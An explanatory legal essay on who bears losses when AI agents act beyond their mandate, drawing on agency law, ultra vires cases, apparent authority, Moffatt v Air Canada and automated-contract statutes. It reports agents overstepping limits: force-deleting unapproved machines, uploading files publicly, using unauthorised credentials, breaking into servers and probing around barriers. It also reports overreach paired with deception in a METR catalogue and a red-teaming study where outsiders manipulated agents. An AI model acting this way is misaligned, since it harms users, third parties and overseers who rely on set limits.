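# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts beyond its mandate

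## What it means for an AI agent to exceed its mandate

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Its mandate is the task it has been given and the limits on how it may carry out that task, including unwritten ones. An agent exceeds its mandate when it does something outside those bounds, such as agreeing to a purchase nobody allowed, deleting the wrong files or entering a computer system without permission. A court may then have to decide who bears the financial loss.

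The deployer is the business or person who puts the agent to work and sets its task and limits. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. Often one company trains the model and another adds instructions and tools to make the product. A third party is anyone else who deals with the agent or is harmed by it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs its own unreleased agents. A wholesaler that rents an agent from a software firm is only a deployer, and may never see all of the product's instructions.

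In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. An estate agent selling a house is one example, and a purchasing manager signing orders for a company is another. The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Under the Restatement, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which has applied it to AI, an agency relationship arises when the principal agrees that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software cannot consent, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Lawyers borrow the rules anyway, because someone has delegated discretion to the software and third parties have to deal with the result. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed the AI agent authorised the agent's actions.

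### Authority, written and unwritten

Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent it may do and what the agent may reasonably infer from that. The inferred part is called implied authority. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate it with a manager who tells an assistant to send a document by overnight mail but does not name a carrier. The assistant has authority to pick one because the errand requires it. Suppose the manager also sets a $100 spending limit and a 10 a.m. delivery deadline, and UPS charges $95 while the US Postal Service charges $75. An assistant who chooses UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable lately is probably still acting within authority, since the choice is reasonable and the price is under the limit. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the $50 difference.

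Even the instructions for this errand left a gap, and those for larger tasks leave too many to list. A buyer told to keep a warehouse stocked will run into strikes, price spikes, discontinued lines and sellers who want a deposit. No instruction covers all of these, and there would be little point in delegating if one did.

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they give an AI agent an objective, a statement of what counts as success. In any setting as complicated as the real world, nobody can write an objective that rules out every bad way of achieving it. Computer scientists call this problem incomplete objective specification. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a legal scholar, treat it as the counterpart of the principal's incomplete instructions.

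The remedies differ, though. Courts fill the gap after the event by asking what the agent could reasonably have understood when it acted. The duty of loyalty supports that test by requiring the agent to act for the principal's benefit, and an agent that breaches the duty may have to pay. Developers try to fill the gap in advance by training the model on sample requests paired with preferred answers. They then score its outputs, often with a second program trained on human judgments, and adjust the model to make low-scoring answers less likely. If this works, the model handles an unwritten limit roughly as the user would want.

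An agent cannot always infer what its user wants, and the right answer can change with circumstances. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent buying groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. A human helper would probably phone to ask whether the shopper would rather pay the new price or go without. One real shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

Riedl and Desai were not very worried about such errors in 2025. They thought it increasingly unlikely that a trained agent with a harmless goal would choose a plan that overtly hurts anyone. They expected the payment system to catch much of the rest, since a card issuer can decline an order over the credit limit and can often reverse a mistaken one. That argument holds up well enough for consumer purchases, but a credit limit does little to protect a firm with a large credit line, and a card issuer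 cannot reverse a deletion.

The confidence in training now looks less justified. In the system card, or published safety report, for its model GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though the absolute rates remained low. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI also warned in the card that the model could act as if anything not explicitly prohibited were allowed. That is close to the reverse of implied authority, under which a human agent may do what the instructions reasonably imply but may not treat silence as general permission.

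Deployers can also widen a mandate without noticing. Frankfurt Kurnit treats settings and permission toggles as possible evidence of express authority, and suggests that implied authority might arise when a user has repeatedly let the agent perform a type of task without intervening. On that view, a company that has repeatedly allowed slightly over-budget orders may have trouble objecting to the next one.

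### Four ways of leaving the mandate

The most ordinary way to exceed a mandate is to fill a gap wrongly. eWeek describes a case from inside OpenAI in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The coding agent could not find them. Without asking, it picked three different machines, stopped the processes running on them and force-deleted the workspaces, possibly with unsaved work inside. The user had not said what to do if the machines were missing, and a sensible human would have taken that as a reason to stop. (One could also argue that approval for three named machines is itself a limit to those three. The line between a gap and a limit is blurry, and litigants will exploit that.)

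In other cases an agent breaks a limit that its instructions state plainly. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported one in which the task instructions restricted a group of agents to local files. The agents could not reach one another's local files, so they uploaded the files to public websites. In a separate case OpenAI instructed a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which told participants to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Clearer wording probably would not have prevented either incident. A technical barrier might have, but OpenAI says that this model often kept looking for ways around such barriers when it hit them.

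An agent can also exceed its mandate by pursuing the goal the deployer set through means the deployer would have refused. In one incident Forlini reported, an agent was asked a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. It tried to find the answer using exposed login credentials that it had no authorisation to use. Similarly, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models had instructions to hack but no instructions to break into another company's servers, according to KQED's summary. Because nobody can list every forbidden means, the deployer has to rely on limits the agent should infer, starting with the fact that a principal's authority never overrides the law.

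Finally, an outsider can misdirect the agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that ran for two weeks in a live laboratory setting, with email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. Other attempts failed, including a request for help forging emails. The study is good evidence that misdirection can happen, but not of how often it would happen in a careful business, because the agents had no restrictions on which tools they could use and the researchers were looking for single striking failures. Misdirection is awkward for lawyers because the deployer's instructions may have been good and the person most to blame may be impossible to find.

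Nobody has a reliable count of how often AI agents exceed their mandate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents (mostly system cards from the developer Anthropic) and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overreached and did something deceptive. In none did it effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

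That is encouraging only if somebody does the monitoring. METR cautions that it depends mostly on what companies notice and choose to publish. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents "critical", and that it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

### What changes when the agent is software

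A human agent who exceeds their authority can be held personally responsible. The principal can dismiss the agent and recover the overspend. The third party can also claim compensation, because the law treats an agent who makes a deal as promising that they have the authority to make it, a promise known as the warranty of authority. Human agents are also personally liable for their own wrongs, such as fraud or negligence, even when they were doing what the principal asked.

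None of this applies to an AI agent. It has no legal personality, so in law it cannot own or owe anything, sue, or defend a claim. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that an AI agent cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. Because an agent has no assets, a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court were willing to enter one.

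An AI agent's lack of fear is a more serious problem than its lack of assets. Few purchasing clerks could pay a million dollars either, and people harmed by human agents usually look to the employer for compensation. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of an estate agent whose client wants to hide a crack in the house from buyers. A human agent refuses for fear of losing their licence and being sued by the buyers, but an AI agent without safeguards drafts the false disclosure. Agency law relies largely on the threat of penalties to control agents, and that threat does not deter software. Any caution has to come from the people who train the agent or set it up, so a liability rule can only work by changing what those people do.

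The loss must therefore fall on the deployer, the developer or the victim. An insurer may pay, but only because one of those three bought a policy. The deployer can also be the victim, as when an agent wipes its user's files.

Choosing between deployer and developer is difficult because both have shaped what the agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents* uses the example of a hypothetical literary agency that pitches authors' manuscripts to publishers using AI agents. The author and the literary agency both give instructions, and the company that built the model has added rules that can override the author's requests, so it is unclear who is the principal and who is the agent. The paper concludes that the literary agency is the author's legal agent and must take full responsibility for whatever the software does. The author can therefore sue the literary agency, but it remains unclear whether the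 agency can recover what it pays from the company that built the model.

### Two cases

A wholesaler might let an AI agent buy stock, but only from suppliers on a list and for no more than $5,000 an order.

In case A the agent breaks two express limits by ordering $50,000 of goods from a seller who is not on the list. The seller agreed to the deal and could have asked the wholesaler to confirm an order of that size. The wholesaler may still have to honour the deal if its own conduct led the seller to trust the agent (apparent authority). Because the goods still exist, the loss is less than $50,000. If the wholesaler must pay and can resell the goods for $35,000, it loses $15,000. If it does not have to honour the deal, the seller keeps the goods but loses its profit and whatever it spent on packing and shipping.

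In case B, the agent breaks into a rival's computer system to look for prices and destroys data worth $1,000,000. It pursues a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. The wholesaler's instructions didn't forbid breaking into computers, because nobody thinks to tell a buyer that. The rival never chose to deal with the agent and had no chance to check its authority. There is also nothing to resell, so the full $1,000,000 is lost no matter who pays for it.

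Four legal rules that predate AI would place these losses differently. Under ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), the unauthorised act is void, and the third party who relied on it bears the loss. Under respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), the deployer bears the loss, however careful it was, if the act fell within the scope of the agent's job. Under the distinction between frolic and detour, the deployer is not liable if the agent strayed far enough from that job, so the victim bears the loss unless someone else is liable. Under product defect law, the developer bears the loss if a fault in the agent's manufacture, design or warnings caused the harm.

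## Ultra vires: treating the unauthorised act as void

A company formed in Britain under the Companies Act 1862 had to file a public memorandum of association, which included an objects clause listing the businesses the company could carry on. Courts came to treat that list as the limit of the company's legal powers, so a contract outside it was ultra vires and therefore void.

When a purchasing manager overspends without authority, the employer can still adopt the contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. An ultra vires contract was void, and the company could not ratify it because it had no power to authorise it in the first place. Neither side could enforce the contract, and carrying it out did not make it valid.

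The leading case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company (Limited) v Riche*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in June 1875. Ashbury's memorandum allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and rolling stock, and to act as mechanical engineers and general contractors. The company bought a concession for a Belgian railway from Antwerp to Tournai and hired Riche to build it. It later repudiated the contract, and when Riche sued, it pleaded that the contract was outside the objects set out in its memorandum.

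The judges in the court below had split evenly. One of them, Mr Justice Blackburn, reasoned that a corporation can make any contract unless Parliament has taken that power away, and saw no sign that it had. The Lords read the 1862 Act as having done so, and ruled against Riche. They also read "general contractors" narrowly, as covering only contracts connected with mechanical engineering. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, said that even the unanimous assent of the shareholders could not have ratified the contract.

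The usual defence of this result is that Riche could have known the contract was beyond the company's powers. The memorandum was on a public register, and under the rule of constructive notice, courts treated everyone who dealt with a company as having read its memorandum, whether or not they had.

The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine just as strictly in *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891). Central had leased its whole sleeping-car business to Pullman for 99 years at $264,000 a year. When the arrangement broke down in 1886, Central sued for nine months' rent, $198,000. It lost, despite some sixteen years of dealings under the lease, because its charter gave it no power to lease out its entire business. The Court gave three reasons for the doctrine: people who deal with a corporation must take notice of its legal limits, shareholders should not bear risks they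 never undertook, and the public has an interest in corporations keeping to the powers the legislature gave them.

The Court did soften the rule in one way. Someone who had handed over money or property under a void contract still could not enforce the contract, but could sue to get the money or property back, or to get compensation for it.

### Why company law gave the rule up

Fifteen years before *Ashbury*, a New York judge explained in the lead opinion in *Bissell v. Michigan S. & N. Indiana R.R. Companies* (1860) how companies could use such a rule to take "all the chances of gain, without incurring the hazards of loss". His example was a bank that speculates in cotton, outside its charter but with its shareholders' approval. The bank keeps the profit if the price rises, but if it falls, the bank disowns the purchase and demands its money back from the sellers.

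The rule did little for shareholders either, because lawyers drafted around it by listing dozens of businesses in memoranda that might have named one. The memorandum of Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, registered in 1910, had a very long list and a final clause that made every item a separate object. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) the House of Lords accepted that clause, so the rubber company had the power to underwrite shares in an oil company.

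The Cohen Committee's *Report of the Committee on Company Law Amendment* (1945), written for the British government, called the doctrine an illusory protection for shareholders and a possible pitfall for third parties. Its example was a company that runs a taxi service although its memorandum gives it no power to do so. The people who sold it the cabs, and even the drivers, might have no right to payment. Hardly anyone checks an employer's memorandum before accepting a driving job, but the directors could easily have checked it before buying the first cab.

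The Committee wanted to abolish the doctrine as it applied to outsiders, but the Board of Trade foresaw difficulties and Parliament left it in place. Parliament partly abolished it in 1972, when Britain was joining the European Economic Community and had to comply with its first company law directive. As Estates Gazette explains, a person dealing with a company in good faith could then enforce a transaction outside the company's capacity.

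The *Companies Act 2006* completed the move away from treating unauthorised acts as void. Under section 39, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution gave it no capacity to act. Section 40 nearly reverses the doctrine of constructive notice. It treats the directors' powers as free of any limit in the constitution, in favour of a person dealing in good faith. That person has no duty to ask about limits, and a court must presume good faith until someone proves otherwise. Even knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not, by itself, bad faith.

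The limits still matter inside the company. A shareholder can ask a court to stop an act beyond the directors' powers before the company commits itself, and directors who exceed their powers remain liable. American law is much the same under section 3.04 of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislation. In the version adopted by the Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 3.04*, a supplier's contract stands despite the lack of power, which can support only three kinds of proceeding: a shareholder's suit to stop the act, the corporation's claim against its own directors, officers, employees or agents, and an action by the attorney general.

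### Where the rule survives

The ultra vires rule was never relaxed in the same way for public bodies. An English council can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised, and in the 1980s many councils took up an activity that looked profitable but that Parliament had not mentioned.

In an interest-rate swap, two parties agree to pay each other interest calculated on the same notional amount but at different rates. One might pay a fixed 10% and the other a rate that follows the market. The party paying the market rate gains if rates fall and loses if they rise. According to *Thirty years of ultra vires*, Hammersmith and Fulham council in London made nearly 600 derivatives transactions between 1987 and 1989. Then rates rose, its losses grew, and the district auditor asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful.

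The case reached the House of Lords as *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (decided 1991, reported 1992). The banks conceded that the earlier swaps were unlawful but defended some of the later ones, and the Court of Appeal had agreed that some might be incidental to the council's functions. The council felt obliged to argue that all its contracts were unlawful. The Lords agreed with the auditor that all the swaps were unlawful. According to Maitland Chambers' summary, they reasoned that Parliament's detailed code for council borrowing left no room for an implied power to enter into swaps.

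The banks could recover what they had paid but could not enforce the councils' promises. One bank had paid Islington council £2.5 million up front in June 1987 and later sued for the roughly £1.15 million that had not been returned. It recovered that balance, with only simple interest, in the House of Lords case *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. London Borough of Islington* (1996). Swaps that had already ended could also be reopened. A judgment on BAILII, a free library of British case law, concerns a five-year swap that had run its full course and left the council £384,409 ahead before the courts declared such agreements void.

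The rule is easier to justify here than in *Ashbury*, because local taxpayers, unlike shareholders, did not choose to invest and cannot sell out. Still, *Hazell* is poor evidence that outsiders can police limits. The banks had lawyers and the councils' powers were set out in public statutes, yet market participants had assumed for years that the swaps were lawful. Parliament had not trusted lenders to do this checking. As a minister pointed out in Hansard on the day of the judgment, anyone who lends to a council is entitled to repayment without asking whether it had the power to borrow.

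### A letter that was not a decision

The Australian case closest to AI agents is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia. Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a computer template, and the system produced and sent a letter that the official had not read. The letter contained an offer to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, if paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had sent the letter in error and that most of the interest was still due.

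All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt, but two ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

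Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the test was whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and would look like a decision to outsiders. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown a letter because of what an employee privately intended. Kerr noted that automated systems were already making decisions in bulk, and doubted that the problem would stay rare. He also worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter when it made a loan. In October 2018, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

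This is not strictly an ultra vires case, because the official had legal authority to cancel all the interest, though he wrongly believed that anything over A$75,000 needed a senior officer's approval. But the effect on the person holding the letter is the same, and the majority's test fits AI agents badly. If a tax office let an AI agent settle debts and no human considered the individual case, the test would threaten every settlement, even those within the agent's mandate. Legislation can prevent this. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. The majority accepted that their account of a decision might not suit every legal question.

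A private deployer could not easily use the argument, because contract law generally goes by what a party's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, even if nobody had that meaning in mind. Pintarich tried to add a contract claim on appeal, but the court refused because he had not raised it at trial.

### Voiding what an AI agent does

Even in 1875, ultra vires would not have reached case A, in which the wholesaler's agent orders $50,000 of goods from an unlisted seller. The wholesaler is perfectly capable of buying $50,000 of goods. The limits apply to its agent. To use the doctrine here, a court would have to treat the agent's mandate as if it were an objects clause. (Section 40 would not settle the matter in the seller's favour either. It removes limits found in a company's constitution, shareholder resolutions and similar agreements, and a spending cap in a software setting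 is none of these.)

If a court did take that step, neither the seller nor the wholesaler could enforce the order. The seller could recover any goods it had delivered, or their value if the wholesaler had already used them. If the price of the goods rose to $60,000 before delivery, the seller would be free to keep them.

In practice, though, the wholesaler would have the advantage, because only it knows what the mandate says. It could keep quiet about the $5,000 limit when the purchase looked good and invoke it when prices fell. The wholesaler would be in the same position as the cotton-speculating bank, but with less justification. Ashbury's memorandum was at least on a public register, while an AI agent's mandate typically sits in private instructions and permission settings that outsiders cannot read, so it makes no sense to treat them as having constructive notice of it.

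The doctrine does not reach case B, because a court can declare that a contract never existed but cannot undo the destruction of the rival's $1,000,000 of data. Nor did ultra vires protect companies from paying for harm of this kind. In *Bissell*, two railway companies had carelessly injured a passenger on a joint service that they said their charters did not allow. The lead opinion rejected their defence as "shocking to the moral sense". The US Supreme Court later explained that contracts are different because a person is free to examine a corporation's powers before making a contract with it and walk away, a choice the rival in case B did not have.

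### Could sellers simply check the mandate?

The best modern argument for voidness is that checking an agent's authority has become easy. Reading a Victorian company's memorandum required a search and probably a lawyer. If an AI agent carried a signed, machine-readable statement of its limits, the seller's software could compare an order with it in a fraction of a second. In case A, it would find "listed suppliers only, $5,000 an order" and decline. Preventing the loss this way is better than any rule for allocating it. A seller who skipped such an easy check would have little reason to complain if the contract were void.

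One system of roughly this kind is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025. As announced, it used signed records called mandates. One set out in advance what the user wanted bought and on what conditions, such as a price limit. Another recorded the exact basket and price. A third showed the payment network that an AI agent was involved. The signatures let the other side confirm that nobody had altered a record since it was signed.

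A valid signature does not prove legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) concludes that current agent protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it is using. For example, an employee who was never allowed to approve $50,000 purchases can still sign a mandate for one. The paper proposes a registry that ties each AI system to an identified person or company, with software that checks each act against signed legal terms. It lists the registry's basis in legislation among the open questions.

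No British or American statute appears to give a signed mandate the effect that the registered memorandum had in 1875. Company law can also use a register to show outsiders whom they can rely on, rather than to list restrictions they must study. Under section 40 of Ireland's *Companies Act 2014*, a company can register a person as authorised to bind it, and the law then generally treats that person as having authority, whatever limits the constitution contains.

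Even with a statute behind it, the check would catch only some excesses. Software can compare prices, suppliers and expiry dates, but it cannot easily tell whether a shopper wanted a $31 carton of eggs. An agent could also split the $50,000 order into ten orders of $5,000, each of which would pass the price check, so only the supplier list would stop them. If sellers kept turning their agents away, deployers would be tempted to sign mandates as broad as the old objects clauses.

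When the limit is clear and the seller has seen it, there is little need to treat the order as void. A seller who has received a $5,000 limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend $50,000, and under ordinary agency law that is normally enough to defeat a claim based on apparent authority. Voidness would add only a ban on ratification, which would stop the wholesaler from adopting the order even if both sides still wanted the deal.

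## Apparent authority: when the deployer is bound by a deal it did not allow

Under agency law, a deal usually stands even if the agent broke a private instruction. If the principal led the other side to think the agent had authority, the principal must honour the deal. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The principal therefore bears the loss, which fell on the outsider under the ultra vires doctrine.

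Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the American test for apparent authority. A third party must reasonably believe that the actor has authority to act for the principal, and that belief must be traceable to the principal's "manifestations", meaning something the principal said or did.

A manifestation can be a letter to the seller, but it is usually less direct. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager, a company email address and access to its order forms tells sellers that this person may buy what purchasing managers normally buy. The agent's own assurances do not count. If a clerk claims a $100,000 limit and nothing the employer did supports the claim, the seller trusts the clerk at its own risk.

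The law does not treat software as an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary (Kleinberger 2011). This matters less for apparent authority than for actual authority, because apparent authority depends on what the third party believes, and section 2.03 extends it to an "agent or other actor". The drafters presumably had human actors in mind, but the test doesn't require the actor to believe or consent to anything, so it fits an AI agent better than most of agency law does.

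*Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, an April 2026 briefing from the law firm Venable, reported that American courts had not directly addressed how traditional agency doctrines apply to AI agents.

### Case A with the facts changed

In case A, the seller of the $50,000 of goods doesn't know about the wholesaler's supplier list or its $5,000 limit. What the seller knows about the agent's authority depends on how the wholesaler set the agent up. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects the practical questions to be what permissions, credentials and system access a company gave its agent, and how the company presented the agent's authority to the other side.

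The seller would probably win if the order came from the wholesaler's purchasing address, on its usual form, with its account details, because the wholesaler supplied all of these and $50,000 is not an unusual amount for a wholesaler to spend on stock. A court would consider that the seller could have asked for confirmation, but businesses routinely fill orders from purchasing departments without checking with a director. The seller's case would be stronger still if the wholesaler had announced that an AI assistant now did its buying, or had paid for earlier orders of $20,000 without complaint.

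Now suppose the agent cannot find stock among the listed suppliers. It creates a free email address, opens an account on an online marketplace and tells a seller that it buys for the wholesaler. The seller may believe this, but only because the agent said so. The wholesaler did nothing to create the belief, so there is no apparent authority.

The seller might still rely on estoppel under section 2.05 of the Restatement, which covers someone who made no manifestation of authority but carelessly caused the belief in it, or who knew about the belief and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. If the wholesaler's staff saw the marketplace account in the agent's logs and left it open, the seller has an argument. But estoppel only helps a seller who has changed position to its detriment, so one that has shipped the goods can claim, while one that has only clicked "accept" probably can't. Some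 states are more favorable to sellers. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined*, a principal can create ostensible authority itself "by want of ordinary care", which puts a deployer who never reads what its agent tells people at risk.

Ordering anonymously would not help the wholesaler either. Under section 2.06, a principal whose agent hides whom it is buying for cannot rely on instructions that limit the agent to less authority than a seller would reasonably have assumed if it had known who the principal was. The wholesaler also cannot safely lower the agent's spending limit without telling its suppliers. If it had let the agent spend $60,000 an order and cut this to $5,000 on Monday, an uninformed established supplier could still fill a $50,000 order on Tuesday and hold the wholesaler to it. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the third party can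 no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized.

Other changes favour the wholesaler. Any seller should question a $5 million order from a small firm, or an order for aircraft tyres from a grocery wholesaler. A line on every order form, such as "Orders over $5,000 require written confirmation from our purchasing director", would serve much the same purpose as a machine-readable mandate. Adding it costs almost nothing, so a deployer has little excuse for leaving it out.

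### Keeping the benefit of an unauthorised deal

A deployer with a good defence against a claim of apparent authority can still be bound if it later ratifies the deal. Venable explains that a principal ratifies an unauthorised act if it learns the material facts and then affirms the act or accepts its benefits. The law then treats the act as authorised from the outset.

In the marketplace version of case A, the seller has no apparent authority to rely on. Suppose a manager realises from the invoice what the agent has done, then sells a fifth of the goods to a customer for $12,000. The wholesaler now owes the full $50,000, because a principal cannot adopt the profitable part of a contract and reject the rest. Selling the goods makes sense only if the wholesaler owns them, and it owns them only if there is a contract. To reject the deal, the manager should have told the seller promptly and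 set the goods aside for collection. Venable warns that a principal may also ratify an act by leaving it unchallenged.

Ratification gives the wholesaler a little of the freedom that the cotton-speculating bank had under ultra vires. But the seller can generally withdraw before the wholesaler adopts the deal, and the longer the wholesaler stays silent, the more it appears to have accepted.

Ratification requires knowledge, which could cause trouble as businesses automate more of their work. Suppose the wholesaler's systems also receive the stock, match the invoice and resell the goods before any employee learns that the order broke the limits, so nobody has knowingly accepted it. A court might refuse to find ratification and order the wholesaler to pay only what the goods were worth. Or it might decide that a company that sets up its operations so that no human checks them has taken the risk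 of not knowing. The second answer seems better for sellers, and it gives deployers a reason to review what their agents buy.

### What *Moffatt* decided

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) when they discuss whether companies are responsible for what their AI agents do. The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it rests on negligent misrepresentation and makes no finding about agency. It also comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

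Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and, a few days later, a ticket back. On 17 November, Moffatt applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused, although a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

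Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

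To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and that a loss followed. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The award was C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. (The individual fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision actually give a difference of C$670.88, so two C$10 slips in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

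An airline sued for negligence over its chatbot's statements could argue that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly, and so had taken reasonable care and owed nothing. That defence isn't available under apparent authority if the airline led the customer to reasonably believe that the chatbot had authority to make the deal.

Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues for the stricter rule because a business chooses the chatbot, sets its procedures and monitors it, while a customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. Hinojosa answers the objection that liability will slow adoption by saying that innovation which works only by shifting costs to consumers does not deserve a subsidy. This is persuasive for promises the chatbot makes unprompted. Hinojosa also wants courts to disregard boilerplate disclaimers. They should disregard a vague warning that the assistant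 may make mistakes, but not a clear notice that it cannot grant discounts, because that notice tells customers that any discount it offers is unauthorised.

Hinojosa's own example shows how a customer can lose. According to a Reddit post from February 2026, a customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until it produced a code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who has to press a chatbot repeatedly for a discount, and then sees the code fail, has a weak argument that they reasonably believed the business had authorized it. A salesperson who spent an hour persuading the wholesaler's agent to go from $5,000 to $50,000 would have the same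 problem.

### The agent as the deployer's tool

Apparent authority requires a seller who can believe that the agent is authorized. If the seller's software accepts every order with valid payment details, it is hard to say whether anyone held that belief. Lawmakers writing rules for automated contracts mostly avoided this difficulty by treating software as a tool and attributing its acts to the person using it.

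The main American example is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 14, enacted in Illinois as the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract between the parties even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did. It also lets an electronic agent form a contract with a human being.

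The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool with no independent will, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. If a company programs a computer to order goods when inventory reaches a certain level, section 9 attributes the resulting purchase order to the company. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws also foresaw that software might learn from experience and write new instructions for itself, and it left the courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

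Treating the agent as a tool can be harsher on deployers than apparent authority. In the marketplace version of case A, the seller's claim failed because the wholesaler had done nothing to suggest that the agent had authority. If the agent is only a tool, the order is the wholesaler's own act, and the seller does not have to prove a manifestation. The $5,000 cap becomes a private intention that the wholesaler failed to build into its tool.

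Courts may not go that far. The Act leaves most questions of attribution to existing law, and its comments assume a program that can act only within preset technical limits. A wholesaler could argue that software that opens its own marketplace account is not such a program. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds a contract made through an electronic agent only where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie points out that this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

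Under section 10 of the 1999 Act, a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a company's electronic agent can cancel the order if the agent gave no chance to correct the mistake. The person must promptly report the error, return or destroy the goods as instructed and take no benefit from them. A deployer whose agent makes the error has no equivalent right and must normally rely on the general law of mistake.

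There is one exception when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them follows it. The party that followed it can avoid an erroneous order the procedure would have caught. If the wholesaler and the seller had agreed that a named manager would confirm orders above $5,000, and the seller skipped the confirmation, the wholesaler would have a good argument for cancelling.

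### Mistakes that nobody saw happen

Under the law of mistake, the outcome usually depends on what one side knew about the other's error. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied that law to trades that nobody knew were taking place.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making trades, which are standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program stopped, and the exchange gradually ran short of offers. This made it look as though two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay, so the exchange's software automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

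The best price available came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its software needed a price to work from even when the market was empty, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would ordinarily have fetched about 12 bitcoin.

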